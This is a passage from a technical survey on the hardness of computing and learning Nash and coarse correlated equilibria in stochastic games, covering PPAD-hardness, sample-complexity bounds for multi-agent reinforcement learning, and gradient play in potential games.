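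They also use fewer types of gate than Rubinstein's definition of the circuit problem, but the implication still holds with smaller constants. Suppose we replace each original gate with at most k gates of the permitted types, where k is a constant. If at most a fraction δ/k of the new gates fail, then at most a fraction δ of the original gates have a failed gate among their replacements.

The 2022 theorem therefore no longer depends on a conjecture. For some constant ε above 0, finding a stationary ε-equilibrium from a start distribution is PPAD-hard in turn-based games with two players and γ = 1/2. This hardness also applies to algorithms that learn by playing, because anyone with the game's table can simulate the play. The 2022 proof does not yield an explicit value of ε for the start distribution.

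### Coarse correlated equilibria

Computer scientists often turn to coarse correlated equilibria when Nash equilibria are too hard to find. Such an equilibrium lets a shared signal coordinate the players and requires only that no player gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. In a one-round game, these conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions, so linear programming finds an exact solution in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

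A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a stochastic game assigns to each state a probability distribution over joint actions, and the players draw a new joint action from it at every visit. In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice at each state, so a distribution over joint actions is just a distribution over that player's actions. Every stationary joint policy is therefore a product of separate policies. Since both equilibrium definitions allow the same deviations, the stationary ε-coarse correlated equilibria are exactly the stationary ε-Nash equilibria.

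Turn-based games are a special case of stochastic games, so finding stationary ε-coarse correlated equilibria is PPAD-hard too, both from every state and from a start distribution. This was the main point of the 2022 paper, because researchers had expected coarse correlated equilibria to remain easy to find. The equivalence depends on the fresh draw at each visit. If the players can coordinate using the history of play, algorithms that Daskalakis and colleagues cite find coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time.

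### What time-dependent policies change

If the policies may depend on the round, turn-based games become easy. The players can plan a fixed number of rounds by backward induction, as in value iteration, and act arbitrarily afterwards. With 11 planned rounds in the same two-player games with γ = 1/2, a deviation can pay only in the later rounds, which have a total weight of

(1−γ)(γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + …) = γ¹¹ = 1/2048,

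so no player can gain more than 0.00049 from any starting state.

In a game with a million states and two actions in each, finding an equilibrium with error 0.0005 takes 22 million evaluations of an action if the players may change their behavior from round to round. A laptop can do this almost at once. A stationary equilibrium with the same error is PPAD-hard to find in the same games. The hardness comes from requiring the players to behave the same way in every round, since the conflict between their interests and the number of states are the same in both problems.

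For example, suppose two gates form a loop in which v is the NOT of u, u is a copy of v, and both exits give a payoff of 0.65. No assignment of 0 and 1 satisfies both gates, because v would have to differ from itself. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 2 chooses action 1 in u with probability 0.56 and player 1 chooses it in v with probability 0.58, so both nodes are undecided.

Backward induction avoids the contradiction because the choice at v in one round depends on the choice at u in the next round. In round 11, every action gives the player who moves a payoff of 0, so suppose both players choose 0. Working backward, the choices at u and v are 0 and 1 in round 10, 1 and 1 in round 9, 1 and 0 in round 8, and 0 and 0 in round 7, after which they repeat every four rounds. Each round's choices satisfy the gates with respect to the choices of the following round. A stationary policy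 must use the same choices in every round, so those choices must satisfy the gates with respect to themselves, which brings back the fixed-point problem. In a large circuit, the difficulty is finding values that are consistent around all the loops at once.

When the players move simultaneously, backward induction still works, but each state in each round now requires a Nash equilibrium of a one-round game. Suppose an algorithm solves each of these games to within 0.00025. At γ = 1/2 the errors in all rounds add up to at most 2 × 0.00025, and with the 0.00049 for the rounds after the eleventh, the result is a 0.001-equilibrium. The difficulty of a time-dependent equilibrium is therefore about the same as that of 11 × S ordinary games. For coarse correlated equilibria, linear programming solves each of these games, so the time-dependent version is easy even with simultaneous moves. (Learning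 such an equilibrium from samples, without the table, is a separate problem.)

The table compares the cases for a small constant ε and γ = 1/2.

| Moves | Solution | Policies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, two players | Nash or coarse correlated | stationary | PPAD-hard, from every state and from a start distribution |
| Turn-based, any number of players | Nash or coarse correlated | time-dependent | polynomial time |
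| Simultaneous, two players | Nash or coarse correlated | stationary | PPAD-hard |
| Simultaneous, any number of players | coarse correlated | time-dependent | polynomial time in the size of the table |
| Simultaneous, fixed number of players | Nash | time-dependent | quasi-polynomial time |

### Simultaneous moves with a fixed number of players

Quasi-polynomial time, in the last row, means time of about N^(log N) for a game of size N, the same kind of growth as in OpenAI's algorithm for turn-based zero-sum games. The two-player bound comes from Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta, who showed in 2003 that every game with N actions per player has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log N)/ε² actions. If each player draws that many actions at random from an exact equilibrium and plays each draw equally often, then by the law of large numbers the payoff of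 every reply changes only slightly. About log N draws are enough for this to hold for all N replies at once. An algorithm can try all such small sets of actions in time N^(O(log N/ε²)).

This bound is theoretical, since with N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, log N/ε² is about 690 and the search would have to check roughly 1,000⁶⁹⁰ combinations. Polynomial-time algorithms are known only for much larger errors, and the best for two players achieves about 0.31. For k players, a simple method achieves an error of 1−1/k, which becomes useless as k grows.

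Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for some small constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game takes at least roughly quasi-polynomial time. The proof assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that following a path to its end in the standard PPAD problem takes exponential time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, September 2026) extends the lower bound to errors that shrink as the game grows. For errors larger than about 1/√N, the exponent (log N)/ε² in the running time cannot be improved by any fixed power.

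Golowich assumed both PPAD-ETH and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture, so only PPAD-ETH is still an assumption. The reduction being quasilinear matters because, if it turned a problem of size n into a circuit of size n², a lower bound of 2ⁿ for the problem would give only 2^√m for a circuit of size m, and the result for games would be weaker.

The results above concern small errors. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that games with more players are hard even when the allowed error is very large. If PPAD-ETH is true, then for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players C for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes at least roughly quasi-polynomial time.

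Their reduction, which needs no assumption, starts from a small game G in which finding a δ-equilibrium is hard for some small δ. In the new game, each of the C players submits a list of t entries, and each entry names one action for every player of G. The lists then go through t rounds of filtering. In each round, an entry's score measures how well its actions do in G against the mixture of all current entries. The filter reduces the weights of low-scoring lists until the total weight falls to a fixed fraction q of what it was. A player gets 1 if their list keeps its full weight to the end, and 0 otherwise.

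The final total weight is qᵗ times the original, so the players' average payoff is at most qᵗ, whatever they do. With q = 0.9 and t = 44, that is less than 0.01. If some round has almost all the weight on entries with nearly the best score, the mixture in that round gives a δ-equilibrium of G. If no round is like this, every round has enough low-scoring lists to absorb the whole reduction, and a player who submits the best-scoring entry for every round almost certainly keeps full weight and gets a payoff close to 1. Each player has this deviation available, so the average gain from deviating is about 0.99, and the profile is not an ε-equilibrium for any ε noticeably below that. Every ε-equilibrium with such an ε therefore has a round whose mixture gives a δ-equilibrium of G.

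Hard games need more players as ε approaches 1, because the simple method achieves error 1−1/k with k players. For example, a game that is hard at ε = 0.99 needs more than 100 players. The number of players in the reduction grows faster than any polynomial in 1/(1−ε), and it is open whether a polynomial number would be enough.

The result also holds for time-dependent policies in stochastic games. Suppose the players repeat this filtering game forever in a single state, with any discount factor, and play a time-dependent ε-equilibrium. A player's total gain from deviating is the weighted average of the gains in each round, so in at least one round the gains, averaged over the players, are at most ε. The reduction recovers a δ-equilibrium of G from the profile played in that round, because it depends only on the average gain. The planned rounds have slightly less than the full weight, which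 raises the bound a little, but the theorem holds for every ε below 1. If PPAD-ETH is true, allowing policies to change over time therefore does not make even a crude approximate Nash equilibrium easy to find in games with simultaneous moves and enough players.

PPAD-ETH is a strong assumption, since it implies that P differs from NP. The related and better-known exponential time hypothesis, about the logic problem 3-SAT, proved false in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic's model Claude each produced a faster 3-SAT algorithm. Deng and colleagues explain that this does not refute PPAD-ETH, because the new algorithms save only a power of a logarithm in the exponent and the usual statement of PPAD-ETH already allows savings of that size.

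## How many samples are needed as players are added, 2021 to 2026

The hardness results so far concern computing time and assume that the full table of rewards and transition probabilities is known. Players who can learn the game only by playing it must also play enough to find an approximate equilibrium. For Nash equilibria, the amount of play needed grows exponentially with the number of players, and the proof relies on no unproven assumption. From 2021 on, researchers found that this amount hardly grows for coarse correlated equilibria.

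### Learning from episodes

At first the players know the states and their own actions, but not the rewards or the transition probabilities. They choose policies, play an episode from the start distribution, observe the resulting states and rewards, and choose again. The sample complexity is the number of episodes they need before they can identify a policy profile that is very probably an ε-equilibrium.

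An episode has to end, so the players cut off the discounted game after H = ln(1/ε)/(1−γ) rounds, which changes each normalised payoff by at most ε. Most papers study games of exactly H rounds and add up the rewards without discounting, so payoffs run from 0 to H. A discounted game fits this form if rewards shrink by a factor of γ each round, and an error of ε on the normalised scale then becomes ε/(1−γ). For a 0.1-equilibrium at γ = 0.9, the players could allow an error of 0.05 from the cut, which takes 30 rounds, and 0.05 from learning, which is 0.5 in total reward.

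The players learn time-dependent policies, with a separate rule for each round. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find even when the table is given. Daskalakis and colleagues also assume that the players can stop an episode and begin a new one, which is reasonable for a simulation but much less so for a real fishing ground.

Truncating the game to a finite horizon can also determine which equilibrium the players find. In the last round of a truncated five-player resource game, taking is better whatever the others do. One round earlier, the healthy state therefore has a future value of only 0.1, below the 5/18 needed for restraint, so taking is better there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first round. All-restrain is still a good approximate equilibrium of the truncated game, because a player gains only by taking near the end. But players who learn backward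 from the last round, choosing the best actions given the later rounds, end up at all-take.

### An exponential lower bound for Nash equilibrium

In a one-round game with n players who have two actions each, a payoff query names a joint action and returns every player's exact payoff. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε > 0, any algorithm that finds an ε-Nash equilibrium of every such game needs 2^Ω(n) queries, meaning at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0 once n is large. Babichenko had already proved the same bound for a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium, in which every action a player uses must be within ε of the best.

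The bound holds for a small constant ε that does not depend on n, but not for every ε. At ε = 0.5, the players need no queries. If each mixes the two actions equally, a player's payoff is halfway between the payoffs of the two actions, so switching to the better one gains at most 0.5. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) states the bound for randomised algorithms that fail with probability at most 2^(−cn), again for some constant c. This rules out any method whose number of queries is polynomial in n and in the logarithm of 1 over the failure probability.

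Rubinstein's proof hides the equilibrium at the end of a long path. It uses a continuous function f from a high-dimensional cube to itself and a path that winds through exponentially many of the cube's regions. Near the path, f pushes points along it. Far from the path, f pushes every point in the same default direction, so evaluating f there reveals nothing about where the path goes. Only points near a path's end stay almost where they are. In the game, one group of players jointly represents a point x and another group a point y. The first group's payoffs are highest when x matches y, and the second group's when y matches f(x), so in equilibrium x is close to f(x).

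In earlier constructions, neighbouring points on the path differed in very few coordinates, so the function could leave nearly all of a point's coordinates almost unchanged even far from the end. Rubinstein encoded the points with an error-correcting code, so any two differ in a constant fraction of their coordinates. The function then moves many coordinates at once everywhere except near an end, so the bound holds even if a small fraction of the players are allowed to play badly.

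The bound extends to time-dependent policies because Rubinstein's theorem still holds when a fraction δ of the players can gain more by deviating. If the players repeat the one-round game forever, a time-dependent ε-equilibrium must, as in the filtering game, include a round in which the gain from deviating, averaged over the players, is at most ε. All but a fraction δ of the players then gain at most ε/δ in that round, and by Rubinstein's theorem, finding such a profile takes exponentially many queries if ε is small enough. Playing in episodes doesn't avoid the bound, because an episode of H rounds reveals the payoffs of at most H joint actions.

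The proof uses games with arbitrary payoff tables. Paul Goldberg and Aaron Roth found that a polynomial number of queries is enough for games with a short description, although their algorithm takes exponential time. The resource game has such a description, since only the number of takers matters. The bound also matters little for small n, since 1,024 queries reveal the whole table of a one-round game with ten players and two actions each.

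### Learning the whole table

The obvious method is to estimate the table and then compute an equilibrium of the estimated game. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe it for players with a simulator that can sample the next state from any state, round and joint action. About H³/ε² samples for each combination are enough, times a logarithm that grows only linearly with the number of players. There are S·H·ΠAᵢ combinations, so the total is of the order of

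S·H⁴·ΠAᵢ/ε²

samples. This works for Nash and for coarse correlated equilibria. In 2021, Qinghua Liu and co-authors showed that ordinary episodes can replace the simulator. Their algorithm, Multi-Nash-VI, needs on the order of H⁴·S²·ΠAᵢ/ε² episodes.

With two players, ΠAᵢ is small, and collecting enough samples is feasible, although computing a Nash equilibrium from them may not be. With ten players and five actions each, ΠAᵢ is 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. The lower bound implies that any method for finding Nash equilibria in arbitrary games needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players, though the base may be smaller than the number of actions.

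### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that coarse correlated equilibria can be learned from far fewer samples. Its bound is on the order of H⁵·S·A/ε² episodes, where A is the largest number of actions any one player has. With ten players and five actions each, A is 5. At about the same time, Song and colleagues found a similar algorithm with the same bound, and Weichao Mao and Tamer Başar found one whose bound has an extra factor of H.

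Nash Q-learning stores a value for every joint action. In V-learning, each player stores only a value V(s) for each state and round, a mixed action there, and a count of visits. The values start at their maximum. When play reaches s for the t-th time in a given round, the player draws an action, sees a reward r and the next state s′, and makes two changes. First, V(s) becomes

(1−αₜ)·V(s) + αₜ·( r + V(s′) + βₜ ), with αₜ = (H+1)/(H+t),

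where V(s′) is the value for the next round. The bonus βₜ shrinks as visits accumulate and keeps the values optimistic, which leads the players to explore. Then the player passes the outcome r + V(s′) to a no-regret rule for that state and round, which adjusts the mixed action.

This no-regret rule uses only the outcome of the chosen action, and it works even if the outcomes of all actions change arbitrarily from visit to visit. Players therefore need to see only the states and their own actions and rewards, not what the others do. If nine other players change their behaviour, the player sees only that the same five actions now have different outcomes. The regret per visit shrinks roughly as √(A/t), where A is the player's number of actions and t is the number of visits, so the number of visits a player needs depends on their own A.

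The learning rate αₜ gives recent visits more weight because early estimates of V(s′) are poor. An error is multiplied by at most 1+1/H each time it passes from one round to the round before it. Over H rounds the total factor stays below e (about 2.72), so errors do not grow exponentially with the length of the game.

For two states, ten players with five actions each, γ = 0.9 and a normalised error of 0.1, we again have H = 30 and a total-reward error of 0.5. The bound is then 30⁵ × 2 × 5/0.25, or about a billion episodes, before constants and logarithms. The bound for Multi-Nash-VI is about 130,000 times as large. The best known lower bound, H³·S·A/ε², is about a million episodes. The billion-episode bound has two more factors of H, and Jin, Liu and colleagues attribute one of them to the learning rate.

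### What the players give up

After K episodes, the players replay mixed actions from their record of past play. They first pick one of the K episodes at random. In each round, they choose at random one of their visits to the current state up to the picked episode, with more weight on later visits. They play the mixed actions they used on that visit, and its episode replaces the picked one for the next round. All the players use the same random seed, so they always replay the same visit.

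A player who ignores the seed faces the average of what the others did on those visits. By the no-regret property, no fixed action would have done much better against that average than the actions the player took, so the replay is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. It is usually not a Nash equilibrium. For example, if two players want to match, and both chose A on half the visits and B on the other half, they always match with a shared seed but only half the time with separate seeds. In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning can use separate seeds and find a Nash equilibrium with the same number of samples.

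The policies also depend on the past, because the states visited earlier influence which episode the players are replaying. V-learning has to keep this dependence because the players changed their behaviour in all rounds at once during learning. The value of an action on a past visit therefore holds only if play continues as it did in that episode.

SPoCMAR, which Daskalakis and colleagues published in 2022, learns the rounds in reverse order. The players first settle what they will do in the last round, then learn the round before it, and so on. Every visit in a given round is therefore followed by the same policy, so it no longer matters which visit the players replay. At each state and round, the final policy draws one of the joint actions the players took there, with equal probability, so it depends only on the state and the round.

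To learn what to do in round 20, the players must first reach round 20 in many different states. For each pair of state and round, SPoCMAR therefore keeps a policy that reaches it with at least a certain probability, if it has found one. It treats pairs without such a policy as giving the maximum reward, as in R-Max. The algorithm repeats the backward pass until it finds no new pair. Every pass but the last adds at least one, so there are at most SH+1 passes. The resulting bound is H¹⁰·S³·A/ε³ episodes.

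Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, reduced the bound on the number of samples needed with the PReBO algorithm. The table lists the bounds up to logarithmic factors, for payoffs between 0 and H.

| Algorithm | Equilibrium | Policies | Episodes | ΠAᵢ or A for ten players with five actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Nash-VI (2021) | Nash or coarse correlated | time-dependent | H⁴·S²·ΠAᵢ/ε² | 9,765,625 |
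| V-learning (2021) | coarse correlated | history-dependent | H⁵·S·A/ε² | 5 |
| SPoCMAR (2022) | coarse correlated | time-dependent | H¹⁰·S³·A/ε³ | 5 |
| PReBO (2023) | coarse correlated | time-dependent | H⁶·S²·A/ε² | 5 |

### Too many states to list

All these bounds grow with S, so they are useless for games like Go, which has roughly 3³⁶¹ positions. The usual remedy is function approximation, which replaces the table of values with a formula that has d adjustable weights. Earlier theoretical work on games applied such formulas to the values of joint actions, but representing an arbitrary table this way requires d to be as large as S·ΠAᵢ.

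Cui and colleagues give each player a separate linear formula for the average value of that player's own actions, given what the others currently do. An arbitrary table of these values then needs only S·A weights. The average changes whenever another player changes policy, so old data become misleading. The players therefore store past policies instead of past data, and play them again to collect new data each time they update. The method needs on the order of n⁴·H¹⁰·d⁴/ε⁴ episodes. The factor n⁴ is large, at 10,000 for ten players, but it does not grow exponentially with n.

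### Players without a shared signal

V-learning and SPoCMAR need shared randomness by the time the players use what they have learned. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) studied what players can do without communication or a common signal. Under their algorithm, the average of the profiles the players used over T episodes is a coarse correlated equilibrium with error of order T^(−3/(3H+1)).

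At γ = 1/2, four rounds bring the weight of later rounds below 0.1, and the formula gives about 21,500 episodes for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants. At γ = 0.9, this takes 22 rounds and the formula gives about 2 × 10²² episodes. Both figures apply when every player learns, after each episode, the exact value of each of their own actions in every state. In a second version, players see only their own states, actions and costs, but this version needs an additional assumption about which states they can reach. For a fixed γ, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε.

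Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, under PPAD-ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such an equilibrium with inverse-polynomial error if the equilibrium must be a mixture of polynomially many independent profiles. Players who learn separately for a polynomial number of episodes produce this kind of mixture. The result does not apply to V-learning because its players choose a new past visit in every round, so the number of possible sequences of visits is far more than polynomial.

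### Still no cheap Nash equilibrium

None of these reductions applies to Nash equilibria in general games. Learners can find a Nash equilibrium without sampling every joint action only in special classes, mainly two-player zero-sum games and potential games. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) improved Nash Q-learning for two-player zero-sum games, so that it needs about H⁴·S·A₁·A₂/ε² rounds of play and little memory. The bound for its extension to many players is H⁴·S·ΠAᵢ/ε², which again grows exponentially with the number of players.

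Function approximation does not help either. Pedro Cisneros-Velarde and Sanmi Koyejo's 2023 algorithm combines Nash Q-learning with linear function approximation, but it has to solve for a Nash equilibrium of every stage game in every episode, as Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. The solutions can also jump when the estimates change slightly, as happens in the five-player resource game near the threshold of 5/18.

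Gonzales and colleagues replace Nash equilibrium with a smoothed solution in which players are averse to risk and choose better actions more often, though never with certainty. This solution changes only gradually as the estimates change, and their method has a guarantee on its average performance. Players can compute the solution efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse and imprecise in their choices. Nash equilibrium is the limiting case with no risk aversion or imprecision.

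Near that limit, the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with the number of players, n. Suppose players in a one-round game have no risk aversion and choose their actions as on the logit path, with parameter λ. A player with A actions then gets at most ln(A)/λ less than the best reply would give, so with five actions and λ = 161 the smoothed solution is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. Once λ is large enough that this error is below the constant in Rubinstein's theorem, learning the smoothed solution of an arbitrary game also takes a number of samples exponential in n.

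## Separate learners and potential games, 2021 to 2026

In some games with many players, a moderate amount of play is not enough to find a Nash equilibrium. In others, players who learn separately can still find one. Each player observes the state, their own actions and their own rewards, and adjusts only their own policy. Since 2021, researchers have proved guarantees for players who change their policies in small steps that raise their own payoffs, and for players who keep their policy when satisfied and experiment when not.

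### Gradient play and its rest points

In gradient play, each player i computes the gradient of their payoff Vᵢ(μ, π) from the start distribution μ, which is how fast the payoff changes with each of their action probabilities. They move the probabilities a small step along the gradient, then replace the result with the nearest valid policy, which is called projection. All players do this at the same time and repeat it.

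Let D(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under π, where a visit in round t counts γᵗ. The derivative of player i's payoff with respect to πᵢ(b | s) is D(s)·qᵢ(s, b), where qᵢ(s, b) is the payoff from choosing b once at s and then returning to πᵢ. At each state, the derivative is therefore larger for actions with one-step gains, and the difference is proportional to D(s).

Gradients describe only small changes, but they also limit what a player can gain from a large one. Summing one-step gains over all rounds, as in Blackwell's argument, gives the performance-difference formula

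Vᵢ(μ, (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)) − Vᵢ(μ, π) = Σₛ D′(s)·Σ_b πᵢ′(b | s)·( qᵢ(s, b) − Vᵢ(s, π) ),

where D′(s) counts the visits after i has switched to πᵢ′. Let gᵢ(s) be player i's largest one-step gain at s. It is never negative, so the right-hand side is at most Σ D′(s)·gᵢ(s). If C is the largest possible ratio D′(s)/D(s), then

gain from any deviation ≤ C·Σₛ D(s)·gᵢ(s).

The sum on the right is the most that player i's payoff would rise if the payoff kept changing at its present rate all the way to another policy. This inequality is called gradient domination, and C is the mismatch coefficient. Since D′(s) is at most 1/(1−γ) and D(s) is at least μ(s), C is at most 1/((1−γ)·minₛ μ(s)).

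*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that if play visits every state with positive probability, the rest points of gradient play are exactly the stationary equilibria. At a rest point, the projected step leaves every policy unchanged, which happens only if D(s)·gᵢ(s) = 0 for every player i and state s. Since play visits every state, all one-step gains gᵢ(s) are then zero, and the profile is an equilibrium from every state. Conversely, an equilibrium has no one-step gains, so it is a rest point.

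Without the condition on visits, gradient learning can get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Suppose one player makes both choices in the game of staying or crossing, starts in state 1, and plans to stay there and to spoil in state 2. The player has no reason to cross while planning to spoil, and the gradient in state 2 is zero because play never gets there. The player therefore keeps earning 0.5, although crossing and sharing would earn 0.9.

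### Why the steps need not converge

Suppose again that player 2 hides behind one of two doors and player 1 guesses which, but now play always continues and the winner of each round gets 1. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the guesser and the hider choose the first door. Each update of gradient play with step size η changes p by η(q−½) and q by −η(p−½). This multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium (½, ½) by 1+η², so the players spiral outward. With η = 0.1, players who start 0.01 away from the equilibrium are 0.5 away after about 790 updates.

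Better step sizes cannot solve the problem in general. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that when players react only to their own payoffs and the current profile, no smooth continuous-time rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among one-round games. A guarantee of fast convergence would also contradict the hardness results, because finding approximate rest points is as hard as finding approximate equilibria.

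Gradient play can still converge when it starts near a suitable equilibrium. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (*On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, 2022) studied games that end with positive probability in every round, which works like discounting. They call an equilibrium π* second-order stationary if it meets a condition on the second derivatives that makes nearby gradients point back toward π*, with a strength at least proportional to the distance from π*. If the players start close enough and take small enough steps, they converge to π* with probability as close to 1 as desired.

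When players estimate their gradients from play, convergence to the equilibrium is not certain, because a run of bad luck can carry them away from it. The REINFORCE estimate needs only a player's own record of an episode. The player multiplies the total reward by the sum, over all rounds, of the gradient of the log-probability of the action they chose. This estimate is right on average, but its variance grows without limit as some action's probability approaches zero, so players mix in a little random exploration. The expected squared distance from π* after K episodes is then of order 1/√K, compared with 1/K for unbiased estimates with bounded variance.

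A stronger result holds for deterministic equilibria in which every other action is strictly worse. Players keep a running total of their gradient steps and project it only when they need a policy to play. Near such an equilibrium, the steps keep moving the total in the same direction, until it is so far past the corner of the policy set that noise no longer changes the projected policy. The players then reach the exact equilibrium after finitely many episodes and stay there.

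Giannou and colleagues could not find an equilibrium that has the attraction property without being strict in this sense, and in fact none exists. If a player has two best actions at some state, every mixture of them gives the same payoff, so no gradient pushes the player back after a shift between the two. The local guarantees therefore cover only strict equilibria, which excludes the hiding game and the turn-based game of keeping and sending, whose only stationary equilibrium is random.

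The five-player resource game has two strict equilibria, if we ignore choices after collapse. If all players start with the same probability of taking, they end at all-restrain when that probability is below 1/9 and at all-take when it is above 1/9. The prior selects between the equilibria in the same way in Herings and Peeters's path method. With ten players, restraint is never a best reply, so every step raises the probability of taking, and the players reach all-take from any start. Each player moves in the direction that would raise their own payoff if the others did not change, but their combined moves lower everyone's payoff.

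### Potential games

Gradient play has a global guarantee if a single function tracks every player's gains. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φₛ(π) for each starting state s such that

Vᵢ(s, (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)) − Vᵢ(s, π) = Φₛ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φₛ(π)

for every player i, profile π and deviation πᵢ′. If all players have the same rewards, their common payoff is such a function.

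A potential game always has a deterministic stationary equilibrium. To find one, we start from a profile that maximises the potential averaged over a distribution μ with positive weight on every state, then let the players switch one at a time to deterministic best replies. No switch lowers the potential, so the final profile is also a maximiser, and no player can gain by deviating alone.

Players in a potential game can have conflicting interests. Suppose two players each have 0.5 per round, and each can take 0.25 from the other. Their rewards always add up to 1, but the game has a potential, equal to 0.25 times the number of players who take, because taking always raises a player's own reward by 0.25. Leonardos and colleagues likewise point out that individual states of a Markov potential game can be zero-sum.

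They also show that a game can fail to be a potential game even if the one-round game at every state is one. The ten-player resource game is an example. Each player's reward depends only on their own action, so the sum of the rewards is a potential for the rewards in each state. Now let eight players restrain while players 1 and 2 change their policies in turn:

1. Player 1 goes from never taking to always taking and gains 0.026.
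2. Player 2 goes from never taking to taking half the time and gains 0.056.
3. Player 1 goes back to never taking and loses 0.081.
4. Player 2 goes back to never taking and loses 0.017.

The players have returned to their original strategies, so the changes in a potential would have to add up to zero, but these add up to −0.016. When one player takes, the other has less time to earn rewards, and a player who earns more per round loses more as a result. If the transitions do not depend on the actions, such differences do not arise, and the discounted sum of the one-round potentials is a potential for the whole game.

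### How fast the players climb

In a potential game, the derivative of Φ with respect to player i's probabilities equals the derivative of Vᵢ. Simultaneous gradient steps by separate players are therefore ordinary gradient ascent on Φ, even though nobody knows Φ. Four facts bound the number of updates:

- The gradient of Φ changes by at most L times the distance moved, where L = 2nA/(1−γ)² and A is the largest number of actions.
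- With step size 1/L, an update that moves the profile by a distance x raises Φ by at least Lx²/2.
- If Φ can rise by at most R in total, at least one of T updates moves the profile by no more than √(2R/(LT)).
- After an update that moves the profile by x, the sum in the gradient domination inequality is at most 2√(2S)·L·x for every player.

Multiplying the last bound by C shows that the players reach an ε-equilibrium for the start distribution within

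T = 32·n·S·A·C²·R / ((1−γ)²·ε²)

updates. The count is linear in n if the players share one reward, since R is then at most 1. In general R can be as large as n, because each player's switch changes Φ by at most 1. For ten players with two states, two actions, a shared reward, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.3 billion updates even with C = 1. A uniform start guarantees only C ≤ 20, which raises it to 5 × 10¹¹. These are worst cases, but they show why C matters: if play rarely reaches a state, the gradient there is tiny and the players are slow to learn what to do.

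The bound guarantees that the players pass through an ε-equilibrium but does not identify when. According to the literature review in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026), Sun and co-authors needed only on the order of 1/ε updates, using natural gradients and assuming a clear gap between the best and second-best actions.

Learning from samples takes longer. The first guarantee for gradient play, by Leonardos and colleagues, needed on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes. Song and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε³ with a different method, in which one player at a time learns a good reply while the others keep their policies fixed. Each accepted change raises the potential by an amount of order ε, so there can be only about R/ε changes. For games of H rounds with total rewards up to H, the bound is R·H³·S·ΣAᵢ/ε³ episodes, where R is now on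 the scale of total rewards. For ten players with five actions each, two states, H = 30, an error of 0.5 in total reward and a shared reward, the bound is about 650 million episodes, compared with about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for learning the whole table. The number of actions now enters as a sum over players, which is 50 here, instead of a product.

Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, returned to simultaneous gradient steps. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples if the players have a simulator that can start from any state, and 1/ε⁵ if they learn from ordinary play.

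A potential game can have good and bad equilibria, and gradient play may converge to either. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A, 0.1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If both start by choosing A with probability below 1/11, gradient play leads them both to B. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that strict equilibria are local maxima of the potential, while equilibria in which every player uses every action are saddle points.

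### When the potential is only approximate

A Markov α-potential game has a function Φ of the players' policies such that, when one player changes policy, the change in Φ matches the change in that player's payoff to within α. A policy profile that maximises Φ is an α-Nash equilibrium. Every game with payoffs between 0 and 1 meets this definition with α = 1, so the definition is useful only when α is small.

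In the resource game, we can let Φ depend only on the expected number of takers, with slope equal to the average of the players' own gradients. When play starts in the healthy state, the match is then within 0.084 for ten players and 0.020 for a hundred. The game gets closer to a potential game as n grows because each player has less influence on how long the resource lasts. In both cases Φ rises with the expected number of takers, so it is largest when everyone takes, which is the worst symmetric profile for every player.

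Etesami's paper of September 2026 bounds the average over time of the largest gain any player could make by deviating. Players see only their own realised costs and use natural gradient steps, which measure how far apart policies are by relative entropy instead of Euclidean distance. If they hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the bound falls as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of steps. If they update their policy at the current state in every round of a single endless run, it falls as T^(−2/15). Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 0.1 after about 10,000 steps in the first case and 32 million in the second.

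In these bounds, a term for how much one player's action can change the transition probabilities replaces the mismatch coefficient. When this influence is small, a deviation hardly changes how often each state is visited. In the resource game, one player changes the chance of survival by only 1/n. The influence term does not shrink with more play, and neither do the terms for α and for biased estimates, so the players approach an approximate equilibrium whose quality depends on the game.

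| Work | How players learn in a potential game | Play needed for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | gradient steps between episodes | 1/ε⁶ |
| Song and colleagues | one player at a time | 1/ε³ |
| Barakat and colleagues | gradient steps, with a simulator | 1/ε⁴ |
| Barakat and colleagues | gradient steps, from ordinary play | 1/ε⁵ |
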